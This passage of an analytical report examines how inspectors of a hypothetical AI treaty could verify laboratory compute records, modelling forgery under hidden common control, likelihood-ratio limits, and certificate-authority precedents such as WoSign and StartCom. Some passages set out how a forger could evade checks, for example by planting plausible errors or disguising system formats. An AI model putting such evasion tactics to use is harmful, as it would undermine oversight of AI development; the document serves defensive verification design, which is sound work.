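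Inspectors who don't know about the administrator will still see records from two organisations and assume that thirty people could obstruct the forger. The contractor in the five-record example had this kind of power over four records. Shared control also makes the forger less likely to make mistakes, because one program can change both tables consistently. If the provider computes its invoice from the scheduler accounts, the forger needs no accomplice in billing, so the fourth view depends on the map of shared systems.

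However, the people who carried out the experiment also know about it, even if the forgers control the records. With twenty researchers in addition to the three forgers, the illustrative chance of exposure is about 21% a year. This protection may not last, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If two people directed AI systems that did the twenty researchers' work, there would be five accomplices and the chance would fall to about 5% a year.

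### Separating duties and protecting people who report

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that an agreement could again raise the number of accomplices a forger needs. It could require separate administrators for scheduling and billing, and require someone who works for another employer to approve any change to a past entry. Accountants and computer security staff call this separation of duties, in which nobody can both make a change and approve it. Many banks also make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks' leave each year, so that a substitute has a chance to notice anything odd.

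Rotating staff has a larger effect, because people who leave a post still know what they did there. If the same three accomplices stay for five years, the illustrative chance of exposure is 14%. If three new people replace them each year, fifteen people will know by the fifth year. That gives 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45 person-years in which somebody could talk, and the chance of exposure rises to 36%. The forger would try to keep the same trusted people in place, so inspectors should look closely at requests for exemptions from rotation.

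An administrator who can switch off the approval software can bypass the separation of duties, and a manager in charge of both approvers may get their consent by asking. A host state could order both employers to cooperate, though it would then have to trust more people. Small laboratories may also struggle to find enough qualified administrators to divide the work.

Protected reporting can raise q, and it gives colleagues outside the plot a way to pass on their suspicions. Scher ranks whistleblowing first among ways to detect covert projects, and proposes anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, his model for rewards, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might collect nothing from a state that broke the rules, so it would need to set up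 a reward fund in advance. Asylum matters more where a government can threaten relatives, but it helps only people who can leave the country. Scher also recommends teaching researchers the rules and how to report violations. Billing clerks and meter technicians should get the same training, because they may otherwise mistake a forgery for a routine correction.

Rewards will attract some false reports, and a rival state could send a false whistleblower to discredit a laboratory. Inspectors should therefore ask for evidence they can check. For example, if a clerk saved the March invoice before somebody altered it in June, the hash of the clerk's copy will match the hash the provider deposited in March.

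## How much a small chance of common control weakens agreement

The accomplice model estimates how likely somebody is to expose a forgery, but inspectors who have several matching records and no whistleblower need to know how much the match should reassure them. This is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the laboratory complied than if it broke the rules. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, because compliant and cheating laboratories would produce it equally often. Common control limits how high this ratio can be, and the limit can be low even when common control is unlikely.

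### The limit on what agreement can prove

Suppose inspectors compare n records, each from a different source, and call a record clean if it shows no sign of a violation. Assume for now that a compliant laboratory's records are always clean. If the laboratory has broken the rules, all n records can still be clean in two ways.

- The violator controls every source and makes them all look clean. Let c be the chance of this, given that a violation occurred.
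- The violator does not control the sources, but each of them misses the violation. Let f be the chance that an uncontrolled source wrongly shows compliance. If the sources err independently, the chance that all n do so is fⁿ.

The second case can arise only in the remaining 1 − c of violations, so a violator's records are all clean with probability c + (1 − c)fⁿ. A compliant laboratory's records are all clean with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore

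1 / (c + (1 − c)fⁿ).

Each extra source makes (1 − c)fⁿ smaller, but never negative, so the denominator is always at least c and the ratio cannot exceed 1/c. If c is 5%, the limit is 20, however many records agree.

The table gives the ratio when an uncontrolled source misses a tenth of violations (f = 0.1). The value of c is the same in every row, which means that a violator who controls the first source also controls any that the inspectors add.

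| Clean records | Full independence (c = 0) | c = 0.5% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 67 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 167 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 196 | 19.96 |

An inspector who wrongly assumed independence would overrate four matching records by a factor of about 500.

To turn a ratio into a probability of violation, the inspector also needs a prior, meaning the probability before seeing the records. Take a prior of 20%, and imagine 1,000 laboratories of which 200 are cheating. Inspectors compare three sources at each, and c is 5%. All 800 compliant laboratories have clean records. So do the ten cheats who control every source, and on average 0.19 of the other 190 get through by luck. The probability that a laboratory with clean records is cheating is then

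10.19 / 810.19 ≈ 1.3%,

or about one in 80. With full independence it would be about one in 4,000. Almost every cheat who passes does so through common control, so more accurate sources would hardly change the result.

### More records or better separation

Once inspectors have two or three sources, they usually gain more from checking independence than from collecting another record. With c at 5%, adding a second source raises the ratio from 6.9 to 16.8, while halving c with one source raises it only to 8.2. Adding a third source raises the ratio from 16.8 to 19.6, while halving c with two sources raises it to 28.8. If the sources are less accurate and miss 30% of violations, adding a third source still raises the ratio more than halving c does, but adding a fourth raises it less.

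A new source can also lower c, if the violator is unlikely to control it. Suppose a violator controls the first two sources 5% of the time, and in only a tenth of those cases controls the third as well. When the third source is free, it still misses a tenth of violations. The chance that a violator's three records are all clean is then

0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0105,

and the ratio is about 96, compared with 19.6 if the third source always falls under the same control as the others. So an inspector choosing between another log from the same data centre and a record kept somewhere else should normally take the second, even if it is less detailed.

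Repeating the inspection does not raise the ceiling. If the violator controls the sources all year, twelve months of clean records from three sources have the same ceiling of 20 as one month of records.

Some violations, such as experiments relabelled as permitted work, show up in neither the invoice nor the power meter readings, so the errors of these sources are not independent. Suppose all the sources miss 10% of the violations by laboratories that do not control their records for such reasons. The chance of a clean set then cannot fall below 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%, and the ceiling drops from 20 to 6.9. Inspectors should count these shared blind spots along with common control, because both make the records agree whatever the laboratory did.

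The same formula applies in computer security. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied a standard test for whether a large number is prime, which some encryption relies on. Each round of the test wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory fault can change one bit of the program so that it passes every number. Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Extra rounds can't reduce this risk, but error-correcting memory, the counterpart of separating the record keepers, can.

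The value of numerical readings has a similar limit. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, if n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten power meters are worth about 3.6 independent meters, and adding more can never make them worth more than five.

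### Why ordinary rates of shared control understate c

Surveying laboratories and counting those where one party has power over all the records would probably underestimate c, because c is the chance of common control given that a violation occurred. A laboratory that plans a forbidden experiment has a reason to arrange control first, perhaps by choosing a friendly cloud provider or giving one contractor the passwords to several systems. A laboratory that already has such control may also be more willing to cheat because it expects to get away with it.

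Suppose 2% of laboratories have common control by accident. If the rate were the same among violators, the ceiling would be 50. But suppose a quarter of violators prepare, and half of those gain control. Then c is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 14%, and the ceiling is about 7. Nobody has data on how often violators of an AI treaty would prepare, so these figures only illustrate how quickly preparation can outweigh the accidental rate.

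Inspectors will also be unsure of c itself. Because the formula's denominator is linear in c, they should use the probability-weighted average of c, and high values of c dominate that average. Suppose they are 90% confident that their search for shared control was thorough, in which case c is 0.1% and the ceiling is 1,000. There is a 10% chance that they missed something important, in which case c is 50%. The average is then about 5%, and the ceiling is again about 20.

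### When perfect agreement is a warning

Even a compliant laboratory will sometimes have a record that wrongly suggests a violation, because a clerk mistypes a date, a meter drifts or a badge reader loses an hour of entries. A violator who controls all the sources can remove such discrepancies. As the number of records grows, perfect agreement therefore becomes less likely at a compliant laboratory but stays just as likely where a violator controls every source.

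Suppose each record of a compliant laboratory is clean 90% of the time, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio for n clean records becomes

0.9ⁿ / (c + (1 − c)fⁿ).

With c at 5% and f at 0.1, the likelihood ratio in favour of compliance is 6.2 for one clean record, 13.6 for two and 14.3 for three. A fourth clean record lowers it to 13.1. With ten it is 7.0, and from 29 onwards it is below 1, so perfect agreement would make a violation more likely than it seemed before the inspection.

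Gunn and colleagues studied this effect in several settings. They attribute it to a hidden failure state, a rare condition that changes how all the measurements behave and is unknown to the person weighing the evidence. Their simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture. Only half of these pots are British, but the test is positive for 90% of them.

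The first few positive results favour a British origin, and its probability peaks at about 95% after five. After that, each further positive in an unbroken run makes it more likely that the pot came from one of the unusual workshops, because an ordinary British pot would fail the test 30% of the time. By the same formula, the probability of a British origin is 90% after ten positives and 62% after twenty, and it eventually returns to 50%.

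Gunn and colleagues then applied the model to police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people. Using figures from an experiment with a simulated crime, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run parade, such as one where only the suspect fits the description, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are biased in this way and half of suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

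A critical reply to *Too good to be true* on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, accepts most of the findings as reasonable "if a bit exaggerated". It rejects the claim about identity parades, however, and suspects that an independence assumption is responsible. This suspicion is partly right, because the result assumes that witnesses err independently in a fair parade, which makes ten correct identifications in a row very unlikely. The result also assumes that the parade is either fair for everyone or strongly biased for everyone. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that police might run the parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others, and that real bias can take any strength between none and strong.

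The pot and parade examples assume that the failure is equally common under both hypotheses, so confidence falls back to the 50% it started from. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead. The inspection formula above assumes that only violators tidy up the records, so the ratio can fall below 1. If compliant laboratories tidied their records just as often, perhaps because an accountant reconciles every discrepancy before filing, the ratio would level off at 1.

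The failure must also make the measurements uninformative. If contaminated British pots tested positive slightly more often than contaminated Italian ones, confidence would first fall and then rise again towards certainty as results accumulated. The assumption that measurements become uninformative fits forged records better than biased witnesses. A witness at a badly run identity parade may still partly recognise the culprit, whereas a violator who controls the scheduler accounts will make them show no violation, whatever the chips did.

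A competent forger can avoid suspiciously perfect records by planting small discrepancies at the usual rate. If the forger imitates honest mistakes exactly, inspectors can learn nothing from the pattern of mistakes, and the ratio returns to roughly 1/c. That ceiling therefore still applies when the records show no warning sign. This is also a reason not to copy the ancient Jewish rule, which Gunn and colleagues defend on statistical grounds, that a court must acquit a defendant whom all its judges condemn. A laboratory that knew inspectors distrusted unanimity would leave one harmless error in the badge logs.

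Perfect agreement is still worth noticing, because not every forger will be this careful. To recognize an unusually tidy set of records, inspectors would need to know how often each kind of record goes wrong at laboratories they have good reason to trust. Such a set may have an innocent cause, so inspectors should treat it as a reason to look for common control, not as proof of it.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

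This reasoning assumes that separate sources are better than shared ones. Philosophers of science call this assumption the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. The thesis long seemed obvious, but over the past two decades philosophers have found exceptions, most of which depend on how an unreliable source behaves.

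Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), compared two positive reports from one instrument with two from separate instruments. In their model an instrument is either perfect, with probability r, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. Separate instruments give stronger support only if

2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1.

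In an inspection, a positive report would be a clean record. Suppose a source has a 30% chance of being perfect, and an unreliable source produces a clean record 20% of the time. The left side is 1.12, so the condition fails. Two clean records from the same source have a likelihood ratio of 11.7, compared with 9.9 for two from separate sources, because an unreliable source would rarely produce two clean records in a row, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable. If unreliable sources produce clean records 80% of the time, this effect is weak, and separate sources give the higher ratio, 2.4 compared with 1.7.

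Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. In his model, an unreliable source has a fixed bias and always gives the same report. A second report from the same source adds nothing, because it is bound to match the first. With the first set of numbers above, and a 20% chance that an unreliable source is biased towards clean records, the shared source has a ratio of 3.1. The separate sources still have 9.9, the square of the unrounded figure. In this model, two fully independent sources always give stronger evidence than one.

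Claveau's version fits hidden common control better, because a party that controls a record in order to hide an experiment will not leave to chance each month whether the record shows it. Even in Bovens and Hartmann's model, the condition for preferring separate sources always holds as *a* approaches 1, and a determined forger would set *a* close to 1.

Claveau also tried to model partly independent sources, and again found exceptions to the thesis. In some cases a small increase in independence reduced the support for the hypothesis, though only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these cases to the way Claveau had measured partial independence. For some settings the measure produces negative probabilities, which are impossible. Landes replaced it with a weighted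 average of the case where the sources share their reliability completely and the case where they are fully independent. With this measure, more independence always helps in Claveau's model. The weighted average closely resembles the formula for inspections, in which c is the weight on complete control. Landes proved the result only for two reports, and accepts that other measures of partial independence might behave differently.

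Real sources, however, are rarely perfect or useless. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, allows unbiased sources to be wrong sometimes and biased ones to be partly accurate. In their model, separate sources are better if a biased source is less informative than an unbiased one, as measured by the likelihood ratio of a single positive report. Suppose an unbiased record is clean for 95% of compliant laboratories and 10% of violators, a ratio of 9.5. A biased record that is clean for 99% of compliant laboratories and 50% of violators has a ratio of about 2, so inspectors should prefer separate sources. A fully forged record has a ratio of 1, which strengthens the case for separation.

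The thesis faces a harder problem when reports concern different consequences of a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the fixed biases and confirmed that fully independent sources are always better than a fully shared one. But they found that testing the same consequence twice is sometimes better than testing two different ones. In one of their examples, a single source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source, about another consequence, lowers it to 67%, because two such rare events are less likely than a source that always gives positive reports.

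In comparisons like this one, the reversal happens only if the two percentages add up to less than 100%. Inspections would seldom meet this condition, because inspectors expect clean records from a compliant laboratory. If a power record matches the declared workload at 95% of compliant laboratories and 10% of violators, the sum is 105%, so checking a second kind of record is the better choice. Claveau and Grenier found further exceptions for partial independence, but they used the measure that Landes criticises. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

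Inspectors may also be unable to give a single figure for c. If they can say only that c is between 1% and 20%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 100 down to 5. *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) examines the thesis for such ranges. The thesis splits into two claims, that varied evidence confirms more and that it reduces uncertainty more, and each fails under different conditions. An additional source might therefore make compliance look more probable without narrowing the range.

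### The value of c on each of the four views

Someone who thinks separate owners are enough would put c at a few per cent once inspectors have traced the owners and secured a direct channel to each record keeper, because the inspectors may have missed a nominee owner or the separate firms may be colluding. At 2–5%, the ceiling would be 20–50. Without a direct channel, the ceiling can be far lower. In the Peregrine fraud, the firm's owner could write the bank's answers himself, so c was close to 1 even though the bank and the firm had separate owners.

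People who look for shared systems would say it is too early to accept the low figure. In the five-record example, if inspectors had compared only the four records that group G could alter, c would have been at least the chance that a violator could get G's help, even after a flawless ownership search.

For the arms-control sceptic, c depends mainly on who the suspect is. If the host state wants to hide the research and every record keeper is on its territory, c might be 80%. The ceiling is then 1.25, and perfect agreement among the records lowers a 20% probability of violation only to about 17%. Adding one foreign record that the state could not alter would raise the ratio to about 12.5 if that record missed a tenth of violations. A seller's invoice for chips could easily miss half of them, in which case the ratio would rise only to about 2.5.

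One view is that partly dependent sources still constrain a forger, because someone who can alter every record must also keep the forgery secret until the inspectors decide. On this view, c is the sceptic's 80% multiplied by the chance that nobody exposes the forgery. With thirty accomplices and an illustrative 1% yearly rate of exposure for each, that chance is 74% over a year, so c falls to 59% and the ceiling rises only to 1.7. Raising the ceiling to 20 would require a 94% chance of exposure within the year, which at the same rate means about 276 accomplices.

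## Whether hidden common control can be found before the records are relied on

On all four views, the strength of matching records as evidence depends mainly on c, the chance that a violator controls every source. Inspectors can lower c by looking for shared control before they rely on the records. Some of the best evidence on how well such searches work comes from internet security, where browser makers have had to find out which of the companies they trust are secretly under common control.

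A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for websites by signing certificates, small files that tie a web address to an encryption key. Before signing, it is supposed to check that the applicant controls the address. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and almost any of them can vouch for almost any website, so browser makers need to know who controls each one.

### The undisclosed purchase of StartCom

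WoSign was a certificate authority in China and StartCom was one in Israel. Gervase Markham, who led an investigation for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used company registers to trace the connection between them. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) describes two new companies that appeared in August 2015, one in Hong Kong and one in Britain, both called StartCom CA Ltd. Around 1 November, the Israeli company's 15 shareholders transferred all their shares to the British company. WoSign owned all of the Hong Kong company, which owned all of the British one. Because the two new companies had the same name, the British register seemed to show a company that owned itself. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, was the sole director of the Israeli and Hong Kong companies and one of two directors of the British one.

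The purchase was legal and the documents were public, although some registers charged a fee. But Mozilla required authorities to report any change of control, and neither company reported this one. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang replied that there had been no "Change in legal ownership" at StartCom, and the next day he described the British company as one of StartCom's shareholders. In early September he was still calling WoSign and StartCom independent companies. When a former StartCom employee tried to publicize the purchase, StartCom responded with legal threats.

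Meanwhile, WoSign and StartCom were both voting in the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for certificates, where a company and its affiliates are supposed to share one vote. After the purchase, each voted on seven ballots, and they were the only two endorsers of one of them. Their votes never decided a result, but other members may have been counting one opinion as two.

A technical error revealed that the companies also shared systems. In June 2016, researchers at the security firm Computest tested StartEncrypt, a StartCom service that issued certificates automatically. Each request included a number, normally 2, that selected the certificate used for signing. When the researchers changed it to 1, the service returned a certificate signed by WoSign and dated 20 December 2015, six months before the request. Wilson put these findings to WoSign in *WoSign issued SHA-1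 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*. Wang answered that the option belonged to discarded code, and that WoSign had stopped using it on 20 December. Mozilla noted in *CA/WoSign Issues* that this did not explain how StartCom could run code that WoSign had abandoned.

Mozilla's investigators also compared the two companies' certificates. Every certificate has a serial number, and for some time WoSign's had always begun with a digit from 1 to 6 when written in base 16. The code WoSign supplied to explain its numbering would not have produced this pattern. According to Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, StartCom closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015 and then began issuing serial numbers with the same pattern. Six of the 16 possible first digits fit the pattern, so ten random serial numbers in a row would all fit it only about once in 18,000 tries. StartCom's quiet days also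 moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

These clues showed that StartCom was using WoSign's systems or a copy of them. Because one company can buy software from another, the clues could not establish who owned StartCom, but the registers did.

Markham published the ownership chain ten months after the purchase. An earlier search could have found the connection, because the share transfers and the new serial numbers could have been compared at any time since 2015. The two companies had denied the connection when asked in February.

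### Backdated certificates and the outside logs

From 1 January 2016, the forum's rules banned authorities from issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated cryptographic method. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date on each certificate, but the authority chooses that date. An authority could therefore sign a SHA-1 certificate in 2016 and date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

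Mozilla found 62 WoSign certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, with start times throughout the day and night. WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type during Chinese office hours, with a visible break for lunch. Mozilla thought it more plausible that WoSign had backdated the 62 certificates than that its employees had worked a 24-hour shift that Sunday, but the evidence was only circumstantial.

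The proof came from Certificate Transparency, a system Google invented in which public logs record certificates. A log can give the authority a signed timestamp, which the authority puts inside the certificate before signing it. The finished certificate therefore cannot be older than the timestamp. Six of the 62 contained timestamps, because Chrome required them for the special display it gave that class of certificate. One was dated 20 December and contained a timestamp from 18 January. For all six, the gap between the certificate's date and its timestamp was between 10 and 28 days. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this class with timestamps, and none of the others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

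WoSign at first admitted fault only where an outsider could prove the true date. It conceded the six certificates with timestamps, blaming delays and a software bug, and the two that Computest had requested. It maintained that all the others were genuine.

Mozilla then examined a certificate that StartCom had issued to Tyro, an Australian payments company. Tyro's old certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and the new one appeared in a log the next day. The new certificate was also dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for the upgrade. It had no embedded timestamp, so the log entry proved only that it existed by 8 June. But it combined a WoSign-style serial number and expiry date with one of StartCom's older signing certificates. Mozilla knew of only one other StartCom certificate with this combination, and it was also for Tyro.

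Markham (2016), in *WoSign*, reported that WoSign admitted in October to issuing 64 backdated certificates, some intentionally and some through bugs that triggered the same process. Mozilla counted two more certificates, issued to Tyro, which Wang had approved.

The logs could expose the false date because neither company could rewrite timestamps that other organisations had signed. Comparing the two companies' records would not have exposed it, because both used the same false date. Mozilla also mentions a log that belonged to WoSign, which would have been much less useful as a check. As a condition of trusting the companies again, Mozilla proposed that they enter every certificate in at least two logs that they did not control, one run by Google and one by another organisation. Nightly deposits of hashes would give inspectors of an AI laboratory similar protection.

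### Treating two companies as one source

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced on 24 October that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, which had missed several of WoSign's problems. Google followed a week later. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, wrote that StartCom had replaced its infrastructure, staff, policies and issuance systems with WoSign's. Mozilla's cut-off still relied on dates that the companies set themselves, so Mozilla threatened to remove them permanently and at once if it found more backdating.

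WoSign's parent company, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360, proposed to own WoSign and StartCom separately and asked that they be treated separately. Ryan Sleevi, a member of Mozilla's certificate team, objected that this would set a dangerous precedent, because a company could divide its certificates among subsidiaries that shared everything and lose only the subsidiary that got caught. Markham was more willing to give StartCom a second chance, but only if it quickly stopped sharing anything with WoSign. Mozilla eventually applied the same sanctions to both.

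Sleevi's objection also applies to inspections. If inspectors discover that a laboratory secretly controls its payroll firm, they should count the laboratory's records and the firm's as one source until the firm has new managers, systems and administrators. A new holding company would change little. Under Qihoo's plan, for example, both certificate authorities would still have had the same ultimate owner.

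### Fides and the search for shared operators

The WoSign investigation took months of manual work on two companies. In *What's in a Name?*, Ma, Mason and colleagues tried to automate this kind of search for the whole industry. Their system, Fides, used 2.9 billion certificates available before July 2020 to work out which signing certificates had the same operator. It looked for three kinds of clue.

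- Issuing software. Programs differ in which fields they put in a certificate and in what order. Fides removes most of the contents, such as names and keys, and keeps the structure as a fingerprint. It links two issuers if they share at least half of the fingerprints of whichever issuer has fewer.
- Network infrastructure. A certificate contains the addresses of servers that browsers can contact, for example to check whether the authority has cancelled it. Fides links issuers that use the same servers or neighbouring internet addresses, after excluding networks that host many unrelated customers.
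- Audit statements. Fides extracted the certificates listed in 1,266 audit documents and linked those that the same audit covered.

Fides assumed common control only if at least two kinds of clue agreed. This was sensible, because the kinds differ greatly in reliability. Another kind of clue supported 99% of the links based on software fingerprints, but only 39% of those based on networks and 12% of those based on audits.

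The researchers compared the results with the Common CA Database, a register that browser makers use and certificate authorities fill in themselves. With some manual checking, they corrected the operator of 241 certificates and added operators for 651 that were missing from the register. Many of the discrepancies were innocent, because the register's "owner" is whoever handles the reporting. Others involved undisclosed control. In one case, the register attributed three issuers to two competitors, DigiCert and Sectigo, but a Taiwanese authority apparently operated all three. An inspector who relied on the register would have counted two operators.

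No complete list of true operators exists, so Ma and colleagues tested Fides on 28 past cases in which Mozilla's community had established who operated certificates that were missing or wrongly described in the register. These cases involved 150 issuers. Fides identified the operators of 48, or 32%, and placed all 48 in the correct group. Many of those it missed had not issued any certificates it could examine. Among the 103 active issuers, it identified 47%. (The paper's introduction gives 52 correct issuers and a detection rate of 31.8%, but these figures do not match its detailed results.)

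Fides found 11 groups whose members had different owners in the register, but two of these were false matches. Google had bought signing certificates from GlobalSign, and Amazon had bought some from GoDaddy, but Fides did not account for when control had changed. A former operator may still matter to inspectors, because a contractor that ran the badge system until April could have altered the March records.

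A match is therefore good evidence of common control, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence of separation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one party secretly controls two record sources. A search detects 47% of such cases, as Fides did for active issuers, and wrongly links 1% of separate sources. If it finds a match, the chance of common control rises to

0.05 × 0.47 / (0.05 × 0.47 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 71%.

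If it finds none, the chance falls only to

0.05 × 0.53 / (0.05 × 0.53 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 2.7%.

Inspectors could look for similar clues in a laboratory's records, such as how each source rounds times, when it has maintenance gaps and at what hours staff make corrections. They should save samples from the start, because a sudden change, like the one in StartCom's serial numbers, may reveal that someone else has taken over. But they would have much less material than Fides, perhaps five or ten sources instead of thousands of issuers. A detection rate of 47% is also probably too optimistic for inspections. Most authorities in the study had little reason to disguise their software, whereas a laboratory planning to falsify records could pay someone to give each system a different format.

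### The separate audits of Symantec's brands

The links between certificates that Fides drew from audit statements were its least reliable, and audit statements can also omit links that exist. Symantec, an American security company, bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010. VeriSign had bought Thawte in 1999 and GeoTrust in 2006. Symantec, Thawte and GeoTrust each submitted a separate audit, and Ma and colleagues found that these audits did not show how the companies were related.

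The relationship became important in 2017, when browser makers decided to stop trusting Symantec after it had repeatedly issued certificates improperly. They had to use audits, technical characteristics and Symantec's acquisition history to work out which certificates it controlled. Google's Chrome blocked 58 root certificates, the ones at the top of each chain of trust, under eight organisation names, seven of which gave no direct sign of Symantec's ownership.

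Unlike WoSign, Symantec had not hidden these purchases. Markham pointed out that Symantec, VeriSign and Thawte shared a single vote in the industry forum because the same company controlled them. The forum therefore treated the brands as one company, although their audits covered them separately. The auditors may have done nothing wrong, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its certificate policies without discussing which other companies belong to the same group.

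An inspector could mistake clean audit reports on a laboratory, its cloud provider and its payroll firm for evidence that the three sets of records are independent. Each report might be accurate, but none would show this. The inspector would have to ask each auditor who owns the audited organisation and who operates its systems, then compare the answers.

Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake. If they count all the records under one brand or contract as a single source, they may discard useful evidence. Apple and Google, for example, had certificates that depended on Symantec's roots, but they operated these themselves, and Chrome exempted them from the block.

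### Copied records and shared mistakes

Besides software and network clues, which come from how organisations produce their records, inspectors can look for signs of copying in the records' contents. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) examines what to do when several databases disagree and some may have copied from others. In its main example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third, and all three agree on an outdated employer for each of three researchers, so a majority vote gets those three employers wrong.

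In this method, shared false values are stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely make the same mistake. A source that copies another also copies its mistakes.

Suppose an inspector compares the job log in a laboratory's scheduler accounts with a separate job log from its cloud provider. Each log gives the wrong number of chip-hours for 2% of jobs, and each error is equally likely to be any of 50 wrong numbers. If the logs are independent, the probability that both are right about a job is

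0.98² = 0.9604.

The probability that both give the same wrong number is

50 × (0.02 / 50)² = 0.000008,

or 8 in a million. If the provider simply copies the laboratory's log, both are right with probability 0.98 and share a wrong number with probability 0.02.

| What the two logs show for a job | Probability if independent | Probability if copied | How many times likelier if copied |
|---|---|---|---|
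| The same true number | 0.9604 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| The same false number | 0.000008 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

If a job used 4,130 chip-hours and both logs give 4,310, that shared mistake is as much evidence of copying as about 387 shared correct entries. It would raise the probability of copying from 1% to about 96%. Copying only some of the entries would not hide the connection. If the provider copied the entries for half the jobs and measured the rest itself, the shared mistake would still be about 1,250 times more likely than if the two logs were independent.

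These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that errors are scattered. Separately written programs may fail on the same difficult case, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If only one wrong number were possible for each job, the ratio would fall from 2,500 to 50, and it would fall further if both programs tended to fail on the same jobs. An odd mistake, such as two swapped digits, is therefore much better evidence of copying than a common rounding error.

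Outdated entries can be just as useful. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, considers sources that describe changing facts, such as people's contact details. An inspector might find that an engineer who left in March stayed on both the payroll and the badge list until May. The personnel department may have been slow to report her departure, or one list may be copied from the other. The second explanation would become more likely if her name disappeared from both lists in the same minute.

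The inspector has to recognise a mistake before using it as evidence, and may not know the true value. Some errors are clear from the record itself, such as 4,310 chip-hours for a job that ran on 100 chips for ten hours. Others can be found only with a third source. The contents of two records may not show which is the copy, so the inspector still has to ask how each keeper produces its figures. Even when the copying is legitimate, as when bills are based on the customer's scheduler, the two records provide only one measurement.

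WoSign and StartCom shared a false value of this kind. Both companies put the date 20 December 2015 on certificates that they issued in 2016. Two busy authorities could easily issue certificates on the same day, but the same false date was much harder to explain unless the companies shared a system or the same person was giving the orders.

### Test jobs of a known size

Inspectors could create an event whose true size and time they know, rather than wait for a mistake. Computest's certificate request is a precedent from another field. The researchers knew when they had made the request, so they could tell that the date on the certificate was false. They were looking for security faults rather than common control, but their request revealed both the shared system and the backdating.

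The following version for AI laboratories is a proposal with no record of success. Inspectors pick a random start time, in this example 2:13 a.m., and run a job on 200 of the laboratory's rented chips for 3 hours and 7 minutes. The job uses 623.3 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,900 at $3 per chip-hour. The inspectors then check whether each source records the job by its own route, with its own delay and rounding. The table assumes that the provider bills whole hours for each chip and, as before, that each busy chip draws one extra kilowatt.

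| Record | When the job should appear | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounts | Immediately | 623.3 chip-hours, with start and end times to the second |
| Chip telemetry | Within minutes | About 187 busy readings per chip, one for each minute |
| Cloud invoice | After the nightly billing run | 800 chip-hours |
| Utility meter | The next day | An extra 57 kilowatt-hours in the first half-hour, 100 in each of the next five and 67 in the last |

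If the telemetry arrives only after the nightly billing run and shows a total of 800 chip-hours instead of minute-by-minute readings, somebody has probably calculated it from the invoice. The expected delays and rounding are weaker evidence that the records are independent, because a program could easily generate all the other figures from one scheduler entry. A 200-kilowatt change would also be hard to see on a site where demand normally fluctuates by several megawatts, so inspectors might need a larger job or several repetitions.

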